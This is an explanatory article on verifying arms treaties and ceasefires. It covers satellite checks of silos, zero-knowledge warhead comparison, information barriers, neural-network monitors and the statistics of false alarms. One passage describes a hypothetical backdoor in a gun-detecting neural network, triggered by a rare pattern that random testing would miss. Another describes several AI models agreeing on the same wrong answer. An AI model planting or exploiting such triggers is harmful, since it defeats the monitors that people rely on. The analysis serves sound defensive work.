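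Warheads are the hardest to verify. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that America's 400 land-based missiles, which carry one warhead each, could carry up to 800 warheads in total, because about half of them have room for three. Russia could add roughly 400 warheads to its land-based missiles. If both countries loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, although the federation thinks this is very unlikely. A satellite might photograph crews adding warheads to a missile, but the closed silo would look the same afterwards.

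### Inspections without inspectors

Three months before the treaty expired, the federation published *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a proposal for checking the treaty's limits from space. The paper assumes that Russia will not readmit inspectors soon. It proposes that Russia and the United States return to the old limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and set up a new joint commission. The arrangement could be a treaty or an informal understanding. An informal understanding would not need ratification and might be easier for China to join.

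Countries have verified arms treaties without inspectors before. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, signed in 1979, but the United States and the Soviet Union observed it until 1986 and used satellites and other intelligence to check compliance.

The new element is what Morić and Korda call cooperative technical means. States would make sites easier for each other's satellites to observe, for example by opening a silo when a satellite passes overhead, whereas under New START they only had to avoid interfering with the satellites.

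AI would have its clearest role at air bases. Radar satellites would image a base in any weather, and software would find the aircraft, identify the bombers and count them. When the sky cleared, a high-resolution optical satellite would photograph the same bombers and read a code painted on each one. Inspectors would then compare the codes with a shared database of where each bomber was supposed to be.

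Morić and Korda demonstrate the detection step on radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base. Bombers are well suited to automated detection because they are large, metallic and often parked in the open at known bases. One demonstration cannot establish how often the software would miss a bomber or mistake another aircraft for one. The software would also be unable to make some distinctions. Nuclear-capable American B-52s differ externally from other B-52s by a pair of fins about 30 cm long, which is one pixel in the best ordinary commercial satellite images. The painted codes would get around this because the host would use them to identify each aircraft.

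Software could also monitor stores of nuclear weapons and alert inspectors to unusual drops in radar coherence, which vehicle tracks cause just as collapsing buildings do. The host could make the tracks clearer by covering its access roads with compacted sand, or by laying metal chains across them that a lorry would drag out of place. The IAEA already uses coherence to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear facilities between observations.

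### Checking one silo

Suppose that the two countries adopted the proposal, that Russia declared a certain silo empty, and that the United States wanted to make sure.

The Americans would name the silo and a period in which their satellites would pass over it. The agreement would limit such requests to a fixed number a year. The notice would have to be short so that a crew couldn't remove a missile before the satellite arrived. In 2000, an American laboratory estimated that loading an SS-18, a very large Russian missile, takes about 12 hours, so a few hours' notice might be safe if unloading takes about as long.

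The Russian crew would then raise the hatch, but it could first cover any parts of the interior that the agreement did not concern.

The satellite would then take its picture, ideally from almost directly overhead. A camera more than about 17° from the vertical could not see any of the floor of a hole with the dimensions of the Minuteman excavation. Little daylight reaches the bottom, so Morić and Korda suggest that the host light the interior. The host could also paint the cover of a missile in a distinctive colour, or put a radar reflector in an empty silo.

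An analyst would then need an image sharp enough to show whether the silo was empty. Commercial images with 30 cm pixels show the inside of an open silo, but it is not known whether they reliably show a missile in it. In one such image of a submarine with its hatches open, the five bumps in the tubes could be missile canisters or protective seals. Morić and Korda think that pixels of about 10 cm would be enough in good conditions. President Trump revealed that American spy satellites can achieve this when he posted a classified image of a failed Iranian launch in 2019.

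If the picture showed a missile, the Americans would take it to the joint commission and ask for an explanation. One advantage of the proposal is that states could publish commercial images as evidence without revealing what their own satellites can do, but these images may not be sharp enough to settle the argument. Commercial images are getting sharper, and in 2021 an American company received a licence to sell images with pixels of about 10 cm. Other firms sell images sharpened with software to the equivalent of 15 cm, but an accused state could object that the software had added detail that the satellite did not record.

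The check would establish only that the silo was empty at that moment. Satellites would then have to monitor the silo to stop Russia from loading it later. Monitoring is easier, because the cranes and support vehicles needed for loading show up in images with pixels of 2.5 to 4.5 metres, and an open hatch at 1.2 to 2.5 metres. If satellites passed every six hours, they would image any 12-hour loading operation at least twice. If they passed every 15 hours, a crew that knew the orbits could finish unseen. Simulations suggest that commercial satellites already pass often enough.

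A person could examine the single picture of the open silo. Software would be more useful for routine monitoring, because photographing hundreds of silos several times a day would soon produce more images than analysts could look at.

### What satellites cannot count

The proposal leaves something uncertain about every type of weapon.

| Weapon | Proposed check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
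| Missiles in silos | Host opens the hatch on request | Whether the object inside is a missile or a dummy |
| Missiles on submarines | Host opens the hatches in port | The same, and any change after the submarine sails |
| Heavy bombers | Radar counts them, and optical satellites read their codes | What each bomber is carrying |
| Mobile launchers | Host marks them and shows them at their base | How many are on patrol or hidden elsewhere |
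| Warheads on a missile | Host takes off the missile's nose cover | Whether each object is a warhead or a decoy |
| Warheads in storage | Radar looks for traffic | How many are inside, and whether a few have left |

Warheads sit in cones called re-entry vehicles, some of which may be decoys. Under New START, inspectors could use a radiation detector to check a host's claim that an object was non-nuclear, which a satellite cannot do. Morić and Korda argue that counting the cones still gives an upper limit, because a missile with three cones carries at most three warheads. They add that a state gains little by passing off decoys as warheads.

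That is a good answer for the missile in the picture, but a state could load extra warheads onto missiles that nobody asks to see. Suppose it had 400 missiles and had overloaded eight. If the other side picked 18 at random, the number of yearly inspections under New START, and always counted the warheads correctly, its chance of picking at least one of the eight would be about 31%. With 80 overloaded missiles, the chance would be about 98%, which supports the claim that large-scale cheating would be hard to hide. Morić and Korda also expect that remote checks would disrupt bases less, so states could agree to more of them. With 60 checks, the chance of catching at least one of the eight would rise to about 73%.

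The two sides could avoid exposing warheads by counting a fixed number per missile, much as New START did for bombers. But the total might be far from the real number. If each of the 400 US land-based missiles counted as one warhead, the total would be 400 even if the United States had loaded 800.

A host could also put an inflatable dummy in a silo, or describe the loading of a missile as maintenance. Morić and Korda answer that bright paint and radar reflectors would make dummies less convincing, and that maintenance at an abnormal rate would look suspicious. They argue that inconsistencies accumulate over the years. This argument is stronger for a slow build-up than for a state that loads many warheads in a few months and no longer cares who notices.

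A state can drive mobile launchers away before an inspection. New START did not fully solve this problem, since the host had an hour to lock down the base after an inspection was announced. American inspectors saw that this was often long enough for Russia to move its launchers out. Morić and Korda expect consistently marked launchers would build confidence over time, though the marks would not reveal a launcher that a state chose not to show.

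An open silo is visible to every passing satellite, including those of third countries. Morić and Korda propose sending the time and place of each check over secure channels and keeping the silo open only briefly. They add that no satellite could measure a warhead's construction from several hundred kilometres away, and that the United States has published closer pictures of its own warheads. Protecting a warhead's secrets is much harder once inspectors can bring instruments close to it.

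Morić and Korda are not entirely consistent about how well remote monitoring would work. They say that satellites could provide the same degree of transparency as New START if everyone cooperated, but also that the chance of detecting a violation would be lower at first. The second claim fits the evidence better. They cite the American finding of no large-scale violation as proof that remote monitoring works, but the same intelligence did not establish whether Russia had slightly exceeded the warhead limit. Satellites would detect more with cooperation, and a slight excess would probably not change the military balance, but it could still give opponents of an agreement a reason to abandon the agreement.

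Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons would be the hardest to monitor. By American estimates there are between 1,000 and 2,000 of them, and Russia says it keeps them in central stores, away from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Morić and Korda concede that satellites are unlikely to catch convoys regularly and could miss the movement of a few weapons. They would begin with visits to sites that a state has declared empty, so this part of the plan would still need inspectors. These weapons also matter most to the American government. In February 2026 its under-secretary for arms control called Russia's lead in them an "intolerable disadvantage" and criticised New START for leaving them out.

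## Equipment that both sides can trust without revealing secrets

To tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, inspectors have to bring an instrument, usually a radiation detector, close to the object. Its measurements could also reveal how the warhead is built, so the state that owns the warhead, the host, fears that the instrument will be used to spy. The inspectors fear that the host has rigged it, perhaps with a hidden switch that makes it accept a fake. Both fears are reasonable, because anyone who builds the instrument, or is left alone with it overnight, can alter it.

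Each side therefore needs its own assurance. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper, set out the usual definitions. Certification is the process by which the host satisfies itself, before agreeing to use a device, that it gives away no secrets. Authentication is the process by which inspectors satisfy themselves, at the start of every inspection, that the particular device in front of them works as designed and shows genuine measurements. They have to repeat it each time because the device usually stays with the host between visits. (The UK government uses "equipment authentication" more broadly, for approval by both parties.)

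Measures that protect one side often create risks for the other. Inspectors would like to take a device home after an inspection and dismantle it. But a device that has measured a warhead may still hold secrets in its memory, so the host wants to keep it. The host could then tamper with it before the next visit.

### Why too much openness can prevent a treaty

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often don't limit their weapons at all because inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn where a state is weak. Arms races are expensive, so a treaty that preserved the same balance of power for less money would benefit both sides. People usually attribute the shortage of such treaties to fear of secret cheating. A state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because this access could expose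 their weaknesses.

Their mathematical model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a secret weapons programme costs 1 unit a year, has a 10% chance of succeeding that year, and would then gain the state 60. Cheating for a year is worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The treaty gives the state benefits worth 10, which it loses if the cheating comes to light. That happens if the programme succeeds, or if it fails but the monitor detects it, which has probability τ. The treaty deters cheating if:

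(0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 ≥ 5, so τ ≥ 0.44

The monitor must therefore detect at least 44% of attempts. The detection rate also has an upper limit, because more openness may teach the monitoring state more about the other's defences. Beyond some point, the monitoring state would rather use that knowledge to attack or to build up its own forces than keep to the treaty. If that point comes at a detection rate of 60%, the two states can agree on any rate from 44% to 60%. If it comes at 30%, which is below the 44% minimum, they cannot agree on any rate.

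In Coe and Vaynman's model, a treaty would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether a state was cheating, however tempting cheating was. The model leaves out false alarms, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent ones would make a treaty harder to sustain.

Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence shows that the fear of exposure is real. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have revealed how little it had in its stores, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count without inspectors. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had given up its banned weapons, because it believed that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow its government. The United States reportedly did penetrate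 the UN inspection body. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, though fear of inspections did not necessarily cause all of that spending.

One proposed approach is to use a third party that could see everything and report only whether a state was complying. An AI system might one day fill this role. The other approach is to build an instrument that cannot reveal more than it should.

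### One warhead or three

The United States and the Soviet Union found such an instrument for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them on its own soil. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the site was banned without revealing details of other missiles.

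A similar problem arose at missile bases. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the longer-range SS-25, which carried one. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, and American negotiators worried that it might hide an SS-20. According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Soviet Union agreed after considerable discussion to let inspectors measure the fast neutrons coming from the canister. Neutrons pass through the canister, and three warheads emit them in a different pattern from one. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, this was the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the weapons' nuclear parts.

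Inspectors under START and New START later used the same equipment to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear, according to Sandia Lab News, the newsletter of the American laboratory that designed the equipment. START also eased the host's worries about hidden recorders. An annex reproduced in the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required the inspecting side to hand over one of nearly every item for the host to buy or examine before the equipment was first used.

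These measurements were acceptable because inspectors used them only to answer simple questions. Inspectors need much more detail to confirm that an object is a genuine warhead of a certain type, and most of that detail is secret.

### Information barriers

An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer. It must also assure the inspectors that the answer is authentic, according to *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007). In a typical design, a radiation detector sends data to a computer in a sealed box with a green light for "pass" and a red one for "fail".

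Some barriers check attributes, such as whether the object contains at least an agreed mass of plutonium, so the host knows exactly what a fake needs to pass. Others compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. Template checks are harder to cheat, but the template is itself secret, so someone has to guard it.

Britain and Norway began developing a barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any, so the engineers had to cooperate without discussing how a warhead is made. They agreed on a design, and each country built a prototype from it in 2009, according to the UK–Norway Initiative's presentation *The United Kingdom* (2012). The first version recognised radioactive cobalt, which was used as a stand-in. The second checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239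 to plutonium-240 exceeds a threshold, which indicates weapons-grade plutonium.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team tested the device in 2012 on plutonium samples of hundreds of grams at Dounreay in Scotland, then modified it to improve its accuracy. The team wrote the software in both Ada, a high-level language, and assembly code, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions, to find out which version was easier to authenticate. Ada is easier to read, but a separate program has to translate it into machine instructions, and inspectors must trust that program too.

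The two governments call the device a research tool. A green light would show only that the container held plutonium of a certain grade, so a host could pass the test by putting a lump of that plutonium inside.

A 2010 exercise showed that much also depends on the host's behaviour. British staff played a nuclear-armed country called Torland, and Norwegians played inspectors from Luvania. Torland insisted on supplying and operating all the equipment, but let the inspectors choose items at random and check them. It refused to describe the warhead's container, so the inspectors could not judge whether their seals would work on it or whether Torland could fool a radiation detector. They finished the visit with little confidence in the results.

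Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that, after about thirty years of research, no barrier had satisfied both sides at once. They blame a lack of trust in the electronics that process and protect the secret data.

### A measurement that never records the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed avoiding the secret data altogether. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

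Glaser and colleagues explain the idea with marbles. Suppose Alice has two bags of 6 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If these buckets held 4,312 marbles each, Bob now counts 4,318 in both. He knows that the bags match, but he cannot work out how many marbles they held because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets. If Alice rigs one pair, there is only a one in ten chance that Bob leaves it for the real test.

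*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a set of detectors, and the dense parts of the warhead cast a shadow. The shadow's pattern is secret, so before the inspection the host gives each detector a preload, the number of counts that a genuine warhead would block. During the inspection, the detectors add the neutrons that get through. If the warhead is genuine, each total is the same as if nothing had stood in the beam.

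In this invented example with three detectors, the agreed total is 1,000.

| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts through a genuine warhead (secret) | 600 | 300 | 800 |
| Preload (secret) | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| Total with a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Counts through a fake (secret) | 600 | 500 | 800 |
| Total with the fake | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The inspectors see only the totals. For a genuine warhead these are all about 1,000, which the inspectors knew beforehand, so they learn nothing about its design. The fake lets too many neutrons through to the second detector, so the inspectors can identify it from that detector's high total.

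Inspectors must also learn nothing secret from the random variation in the counts. Radiation counts typically vary by about the square root of their average, so a count of 1,000 varies by about 32, and the fake's excess of 200 is far too large to be chance. If the host could preload exactly 700 counts at the second detector every time, only the 300 counts from the beam would vary, by about 17, and inspectors who saw many results could work back from 17 to 300. The host avoids this by producing the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies. The variance is then 1,000 at every detector, including the second, where it is the sum of 700 and 300.

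A dishonest host could prepare a preload to match the fake. With 400, 500 and 200 in the detectors, the fake would also give totals of 1,000. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly choose which preloaded set to use on which object, and one of the objects is a reference warhead they already believe is genuine. If the host brings one fake and one matching preload, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors will use that preload on the reference warhead and the other on the fake. The second detector would then show 1,200 for the fake and 800 for the reference warhead. Over five rounds with new preloads, the chance of catching the host rises to 31 in 32, or about 97%, which Glaser (2015) rounds to 95% in a talk at Los Alamos.

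### Testing it on metal cubes

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. The test used seven glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike. The tubes contain no electronics, so neither side could hide a program in them. The bubbles stay in place long enough to serve as a preload.

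The team measured each object ten times and added up the bubbles, aiming for a total of 1,191 per detector. An object identical to the reference gave a flat result that varied only as much as expected by chance. The software easily identified three fakes, in which the team had swapped the pattern from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. The fourth fake, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave a result much closer to that of a genuine object. A genuine object would deviate that much about 1.3% of the time. If the parties had agreed to reject only results that a genuine object would produce less than 1% of the time, this fake would have passed.

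Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection. Suppose that there are ten objects, nine of them fakes with matching preloads, and that a measurement misses a mismatch 10% of the time. The host escapes if the reference warhead happens to get the one genuine preload, or if the measurements miss the mix-up:

1/10 + 0.1 × 9/10 = 0.19

A 19% chance of going undetected might not tempt many governments to cheat, and a second independent round would reduce it to about 4%. But the experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material, so it doesn't establish how often the method would miss a realistic fake warhead.

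In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia review the 2014 proposal and raise further problems. The method shows only that objects match, so if the reference object isn't a real warhead, every object could be an identical empty container. Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest taking the reference object from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to put fakes on its own missiles, but inspectors would then have to guard the reference object for as long as inspections continued.

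Mistakes can also reveal the secret. If the beam failed in the example above, the detectors would show 400, 700 and 200, and the inspectors could subtract these from 1,000 to get the secret pattern. A slight misalignment would leave faint outlines of the warhead's parts, which could become clearer over many inspections. Philippe and colleagues have both sides monitor the beam, which helps with beam failure but not misalignment.

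The Sandia team's favorite idea was to let inspectors choose at the last minute. This doesn't depend on neutrons or bubbles, so inspectors could do it with other equipment too.

### A computer from the 1980s

Kütt and Glaser kept the electronics but made them simple enough for both sides to check. They built an information barrier based on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its entire circuit. The chip has little room for hidden functions, and its designers are very unlikely to have sabotaged it for warhead inspections, since nobody had planned these when the chip was designed in the 1970s.

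The computer sorts gamma rays by energy into 256 channels, merges these into 12 groups and compares them with a template:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² ÷ Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the measured count in group i, and Tᵢ is the template's count. If the template's count in a group is 400, a measured count of 430 adds (430 − 400)² ÷ 400 = 2.25 to the total, and a count of 500 adds 25. The device accepts an object if the total over all 12 groups is below a threshold, which Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set at 100.

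They tested it 150 times on a radioactive cobalt source and 150 times on the same source with a weak caesium source added. The two sets of scores were clearly distinct, and each measurement took two or three minutes. The program is about 4,000 bytes, less than a page or two of plain text.

The test shows that such a simple computer is good enough for the task, at least with small laboratory sources, but not that two adversaries would trust it. Kütt and Glaser had to add two new circuit boards, which both sides would also need to check, and a cheat could hide a modern chip inside an old casing. They propose using an X-ray microscope to compare the chip with the known design.

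### When the device contains a neural network

A monitor on a ceasefire line might use a neural network to find guns in drone video, and both armies would need to trust it. The program that runs a network can be short and easy to read. But the network's behavior depends on numbers set during training, often millions of them, and nobody can look through these and find a rule such as "a long barrel means a gun". Ten million numbers of four bytes each take up 10,000 times as much space as Kütt and Glaser's program.

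*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with the INF neutron detector, which experts from either side could check against objective physical standards. Researchers are developing ways to work out what happens inside a neural network, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods cannot yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

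The contrast is less sharp for a network that only detects guns, because both sides can test it on labelled images. Such tests measure its usual accuracy well but are poor at revealing behaviour that someone has hidden. Suppose a network ignores any gun next to a pattern that occurs in one image in a million. A test on 10,000 random images would have about a 1% chance of including the pattern, but the army that planted the behaviour could produce the pattern whenever it wanted.

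Training data can also favour one side without anyone intending it. If most of the training images show northern guns, the network might find 18 of 20 hidden northern guns but only 12 of 20 southern ones. Its overall detection rate of 75% would look fair to anyone who didn't check the results for each army separately.

Old computers are too slow to run neural networks that analyze images. Such a network often needs about a billion multiplications per picture. A 6502 processor takes roughly 100 steps for each multiplication and performs a million steps a second, so one picture would take more than a day. The armies would therefore need modern chips that neither could fully inspect.

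Neural networks also make equipment harder to certify. A trained network can retain traces of its training examples, so a host that shares one trained on secret measurements might reveal some of them. Even a network that nobody has rigged can produce wrong results if someone uses decoys, forges recordings or tampers with the camera.

### Building and sealing the network together

The two armies could collect and label the training images together, then measure the detection rate separately for northern and southern guns. This would expose the imbalance in the example above. But each army knows its own camouflage best and has good reason not to supply pictures of it, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The armies might also disagree about labels. If they kept only the images on which they agreed, the network would learn little about doubtful cases, which are the most likely to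 cause disputes.

Joint data could help rule out hidden behaviour if each army ran the training itself. With the same images, program and starting numbers, and suitably matched computers, both should get the same network. If they did, neither could have altered it during training. Any trick would have to be in the images or the program, which both sides can examine, though a subtle one could be hard to find among a million images.

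The armies would then want to check that nobody had replaced the agreed network. They could calculate its hash, a short code that changes completely if even one number in the file is different. Before each use, both sides would recalculate the hash and compare it with the agreed one. Seals on the case would help protect the rest of the machine, which could otherwise be altered to display the right hash while running a different network. A matching hash would prove only that the network had not changed since the agreement, so any hidden behaviour it had then would still be there.

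The two sides also have to trust the hash function. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for tracking warheads with "dual-trust hash combiners", which combine hash functions so that each side needs to trust only one of them. The prototype includes GOST, a Russian standard hash function. It also uses digital zero-knowledge proofs to show that a state is complying without revealing where its warheads are.

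In principle, similar proofs could show that the agreed network examined a particular image and found no gun, without revealing the image. Marleau and colleagues note that such proofs can cover any computation but require a lot of computing power. The proof would still be valid if the network had missed a gun in the image.

### Signed recordings and duplicate devices

A camera can sign its recordings with a secret key, as the monitors' drones in Kemp's proposal would sign their radio messages. Anyone could then check that a recording came from that camera and that nobody had changed it since. Signed recordings would meet much of the northern army's concern about seismic stations on southern soil, because the south could no longer edit the data unnoticed. But a signature doesn't show that the scene was genuine, since a camera will also sign a picture of an inflatable gun. The signature is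 also worthless if someone has extracted the key from the camera.

Choosing at random among duplicate devices works better against rigged hardware. Suppose the host supplies ten devices, and the inspectors pick one to use and four others to take apart. The host succeeds in cheating if the inspectors use a rigged device and find no rigged ones among the four. Its chance of success is 10% if it rigs one device, about 11% if it rigs two, and 2% if it rigs five. The inspectors can keep the devices they take apart, because these have never measured anything secret. According to the UK–Norway Initiative, random choice in the 2010 exercise went "some way" towards making up for the host supplying the equipment.

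If the devices run a neural network, this protects the hardware but not the network. All ten devices contain the same file, so if the network misses guns next to a certain pattern, every copy does. Taking a device apart would reveal an extra transmitter, but not how a network of ten million numbers will respond to an image nobody has tested.

### Letting each side run its own copy

The best safeguard for a ceasefire is probably to give both armies the same digitally signed recordings and let each search them with its own software. The nuclear test ban treaty's data centre already shares its raw data this way. Neither army then has to trust a shared neural network that the other helped to train. If one army's software finds a gun that the shared network missed, that army can ask a person to look at the video.

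Two networks may still miss the same gun. If each misses 10% of guns and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If they were trained on similar images, the same camouflage will probably hide guns from both, and both could miss as many as 10%. Forged footage would mislead both networks. As with the OSCE's drone video, the footage could help each army target the other's guns, so the armies could delay it or limit it to the zone from which both have agreed to withdraw.

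The two sides could also start with a task in which mistakes matter less, such as deciding which footage people should watch first. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones.

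Neither side can share the raw data on a warhead, so each would have to rely on a device it couldn't fully check with its own software. But the device may not need a neural network. Kütt and Glaser told their two sources apart with 12 numbers and a formula that inspectors can check by hand.

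## How accurate a monitor must be

Monitoring equipment makes mistakes even when nobody has tampered with it. How many mistakes two adversaries can tolerate depends on how rare violations are and what an alarm triggers.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose microphones along the river between the two armies pick up 20,000 loud events a day. Most are lorries, thunder and quarry blasts, but 100 are shells landing. Software flags the events it classifies as shelling. It flags 95% of the shells (its detection rate, β) and 1% of the other events (its false-alarm rate, α).

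The software flags 95 of the 100 shells and 1% of the 19,900 innocent events, which adds 199 false alarms. Only 95 of its 294 alarms are real, a precision of about 32%. Yet it classifies 99% of all events correctly, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that figure.

If b is the base rate, here 100 in 20,000 or 0.5%, then:

precision = βb ÷ (βb + α(1 − b))

A better detection rate would hardly help. If the software found all 100 shells, its precision would rise only to 33%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 49%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concludes that the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that detects computer break-ins. To reach a precision of 95% without finding more shells, the river software could flag at most about one in every 4,000 innocent events.

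Precision also falls as the ceasefire takes hold. If the armies fire one shell a day instead of 100, the software still raises about 200 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 200 is real. The staff would probably stop taking alarms seriously at a time when even a single shell is important news.

Police in New York have had this problem with ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that locates gunfire. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* found that the system met its contractual targets, which focus on avoiding missed incidents, but the Comptroller reported that only 13% of its alerts led to confirmed shootings. Smart Cities Dive reported that the share was 20% at best, and that the company thought the audit used the wrong metrics. The company has a point, since officers who find no casings or witnesses cannot confirm a shooting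 even if one happened. The true precision is probably higher than 13%, but the contract evidently did not require the company to keep it high.

### Adding a second sensor

The monitor can cut false alarms by requiring a second sensor to confirm each alarm. Suppose a seismometer detects 90% of shells and wrongly flags 2% of other events. If its errors are independent of the microphones' errors, it confirms 90% of the 95 real alarms, or about 86, and 2% of the 199 false ones, or about 4. Precision rises from 32% to 96%, but the monitor now misses about 14 shells a day instead of 5.

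The monitor could instead raise an alarm when either sensor flags an event. It would then miss almost no events, but it would raise 593 false alarms a day.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Shells found per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphones alone | 95 | 199 | 32% |
| Both sensors agree | 86 | 4 | 96% |
| Either sensor | 99.5 | 593 | 14% |
| Both agree, but thunder can fool both | 86 | 52 | 62% |

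The last row shows what happens when the sensors' errors are related. Suppose thunder causes 100 of the microphones' 199 false alarms and also sets off the seismometer half the time. The seismometer then confirms about 2 of the other 99 false alarms but 50 of the 100 caused by thunder, so it adds little during a thunderstorm.

Bad weather can also make both sensors miss real shells. In a gale, wind noise might cut the microphones' detection rate to 30% and the seismometer's to 20%. Only 6% of shells would then be detected by both sensors, and 44% by at least one. Gales may be too rare to affect the average detection rate for the year much, but an army could wait for one before shelling a village.

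A second AI program looking at the same picture is a particularly weak second sensor. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 AI models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic simple questions that most people can answer, in groups of four similar versions. In one group about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions together produced only 11 wrong answers. If a monitor had asked several of these models to check each other on that question, most of them would have agreed on a wrong answer.

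Even two truly independent sensors can raise mostly false alarms in a quiet ceasefire. With one shell a day, the pair that had a precision of 96% would drop to 18%, or nearly five false alarms for every real one.

### When compliance pays

A monitor can deter violations without catching every one, as long as a party expects to do worse by cheating than by complying. Coe and Vaynman's model gave a minimum detection rate for this but left out false alarms. A simple condition accounts for them too.

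From here on, α and β are probabilities for one party over a fixed period, such as a week. β is the chance that the monitor flags a party that cheats, and α is the chance that it flags a party that complies. A party that cheats gains g if the monitor doesn't flag it, and any flagged party incurs a penalty p.

On average, a cheat gets (1 − β)g − βp, and a party that complies gets −αp, because the monitor sometimes flags it by mistake. Compliance pays when:

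−αp ≥ (1 − β)g − βp

which is the same as:

(β − α)p ≥ (1 − β)g

The left side is the extra penalty a cheat can expect, and the right side is its expected gain. Solving for β gives the lowest detection rate that deters cheating:

β ≥ (g + αp) ÷ (g + p)

If a party gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 whenever it is flagged, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate needs a detection rate of 24% to deter violations. With a 50% false-alarm rate, it needs a detection rate of 60%, because a party that expects to be penalized even if it complies has less reason to comply.

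These figures look encouragingly low, but they are sensitive to the assumptions.

| Assumption | β needed if α is 5% | β needed if α is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, penalty 4 | 24% | 60% |
| The cheat keeps the gain even if caught | 30% | 75% |
| The gain is 8 instead of 1 | 68% | 83% |
| An investigation clears the innocent, who lose only 1 | 21% | 30% |

An army that seizes a hill may well keep it after the monitor reports the attack, and the gain from a surprise offensive could be far larger than any penalty. The last row shows the value of a good investigation. If false alarms are common but do little harm to the innocent party, the required detection rate falls by half with the same sensors.

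Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee that anyone would sign the agreement. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, a party that always complies loses an average of 2 a week to penalties, twice what it would gain by cheating successfully. It would lose more by cheating, but it might lose less by leaving the agreement. The model omits gun crews who fire without orders and enemies who stage an incident to get the other side punished, and it assumes that someone will impose the penalty.

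Even when false alarms are rare per event, each party can still be very likely to face one. Requiring the two sensors to agree means that only about one innocent event in 5,000 is wrongly flagged, but that still produces four false alarms a day. If these fall evenly on the two armies, an army that never fires has about an 86% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day and is almost certain to have one within a week.

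### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first work on it. In their models, called inspection games, an inspector wants the other party to comply, and that party may want to cheat. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives a condition that becomes the one above if a false alarm harms a party as much as being caught cheating. He assumes a false alarm harms it less, as in the last row of the table.

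Avenhaus also lets the inspector decide whether to check at all, which produces an awkward result. If the other party always complied, checking would bring the inspector only false alarms, which cost the inspector something too. The inspector would do better to stop. But once the inspector stops, the other party does better by cheating. So neither constant compliance nor constant cheating is stable, and the party cheats with some probability q:

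1/q = 1 + (m/e) × (β/α)

Here e is the inspector's loss from a false alarm, and m is how much worse a missed violation is for the inspector than a detected one. With m = 4, e = 1 and β = 90%, the party cheats about 1.4% of the time if the false-alarm rate is 5%, and about 12% if it is 50%. False alarms encourage cheating here because they make the inspector reluctant to check.

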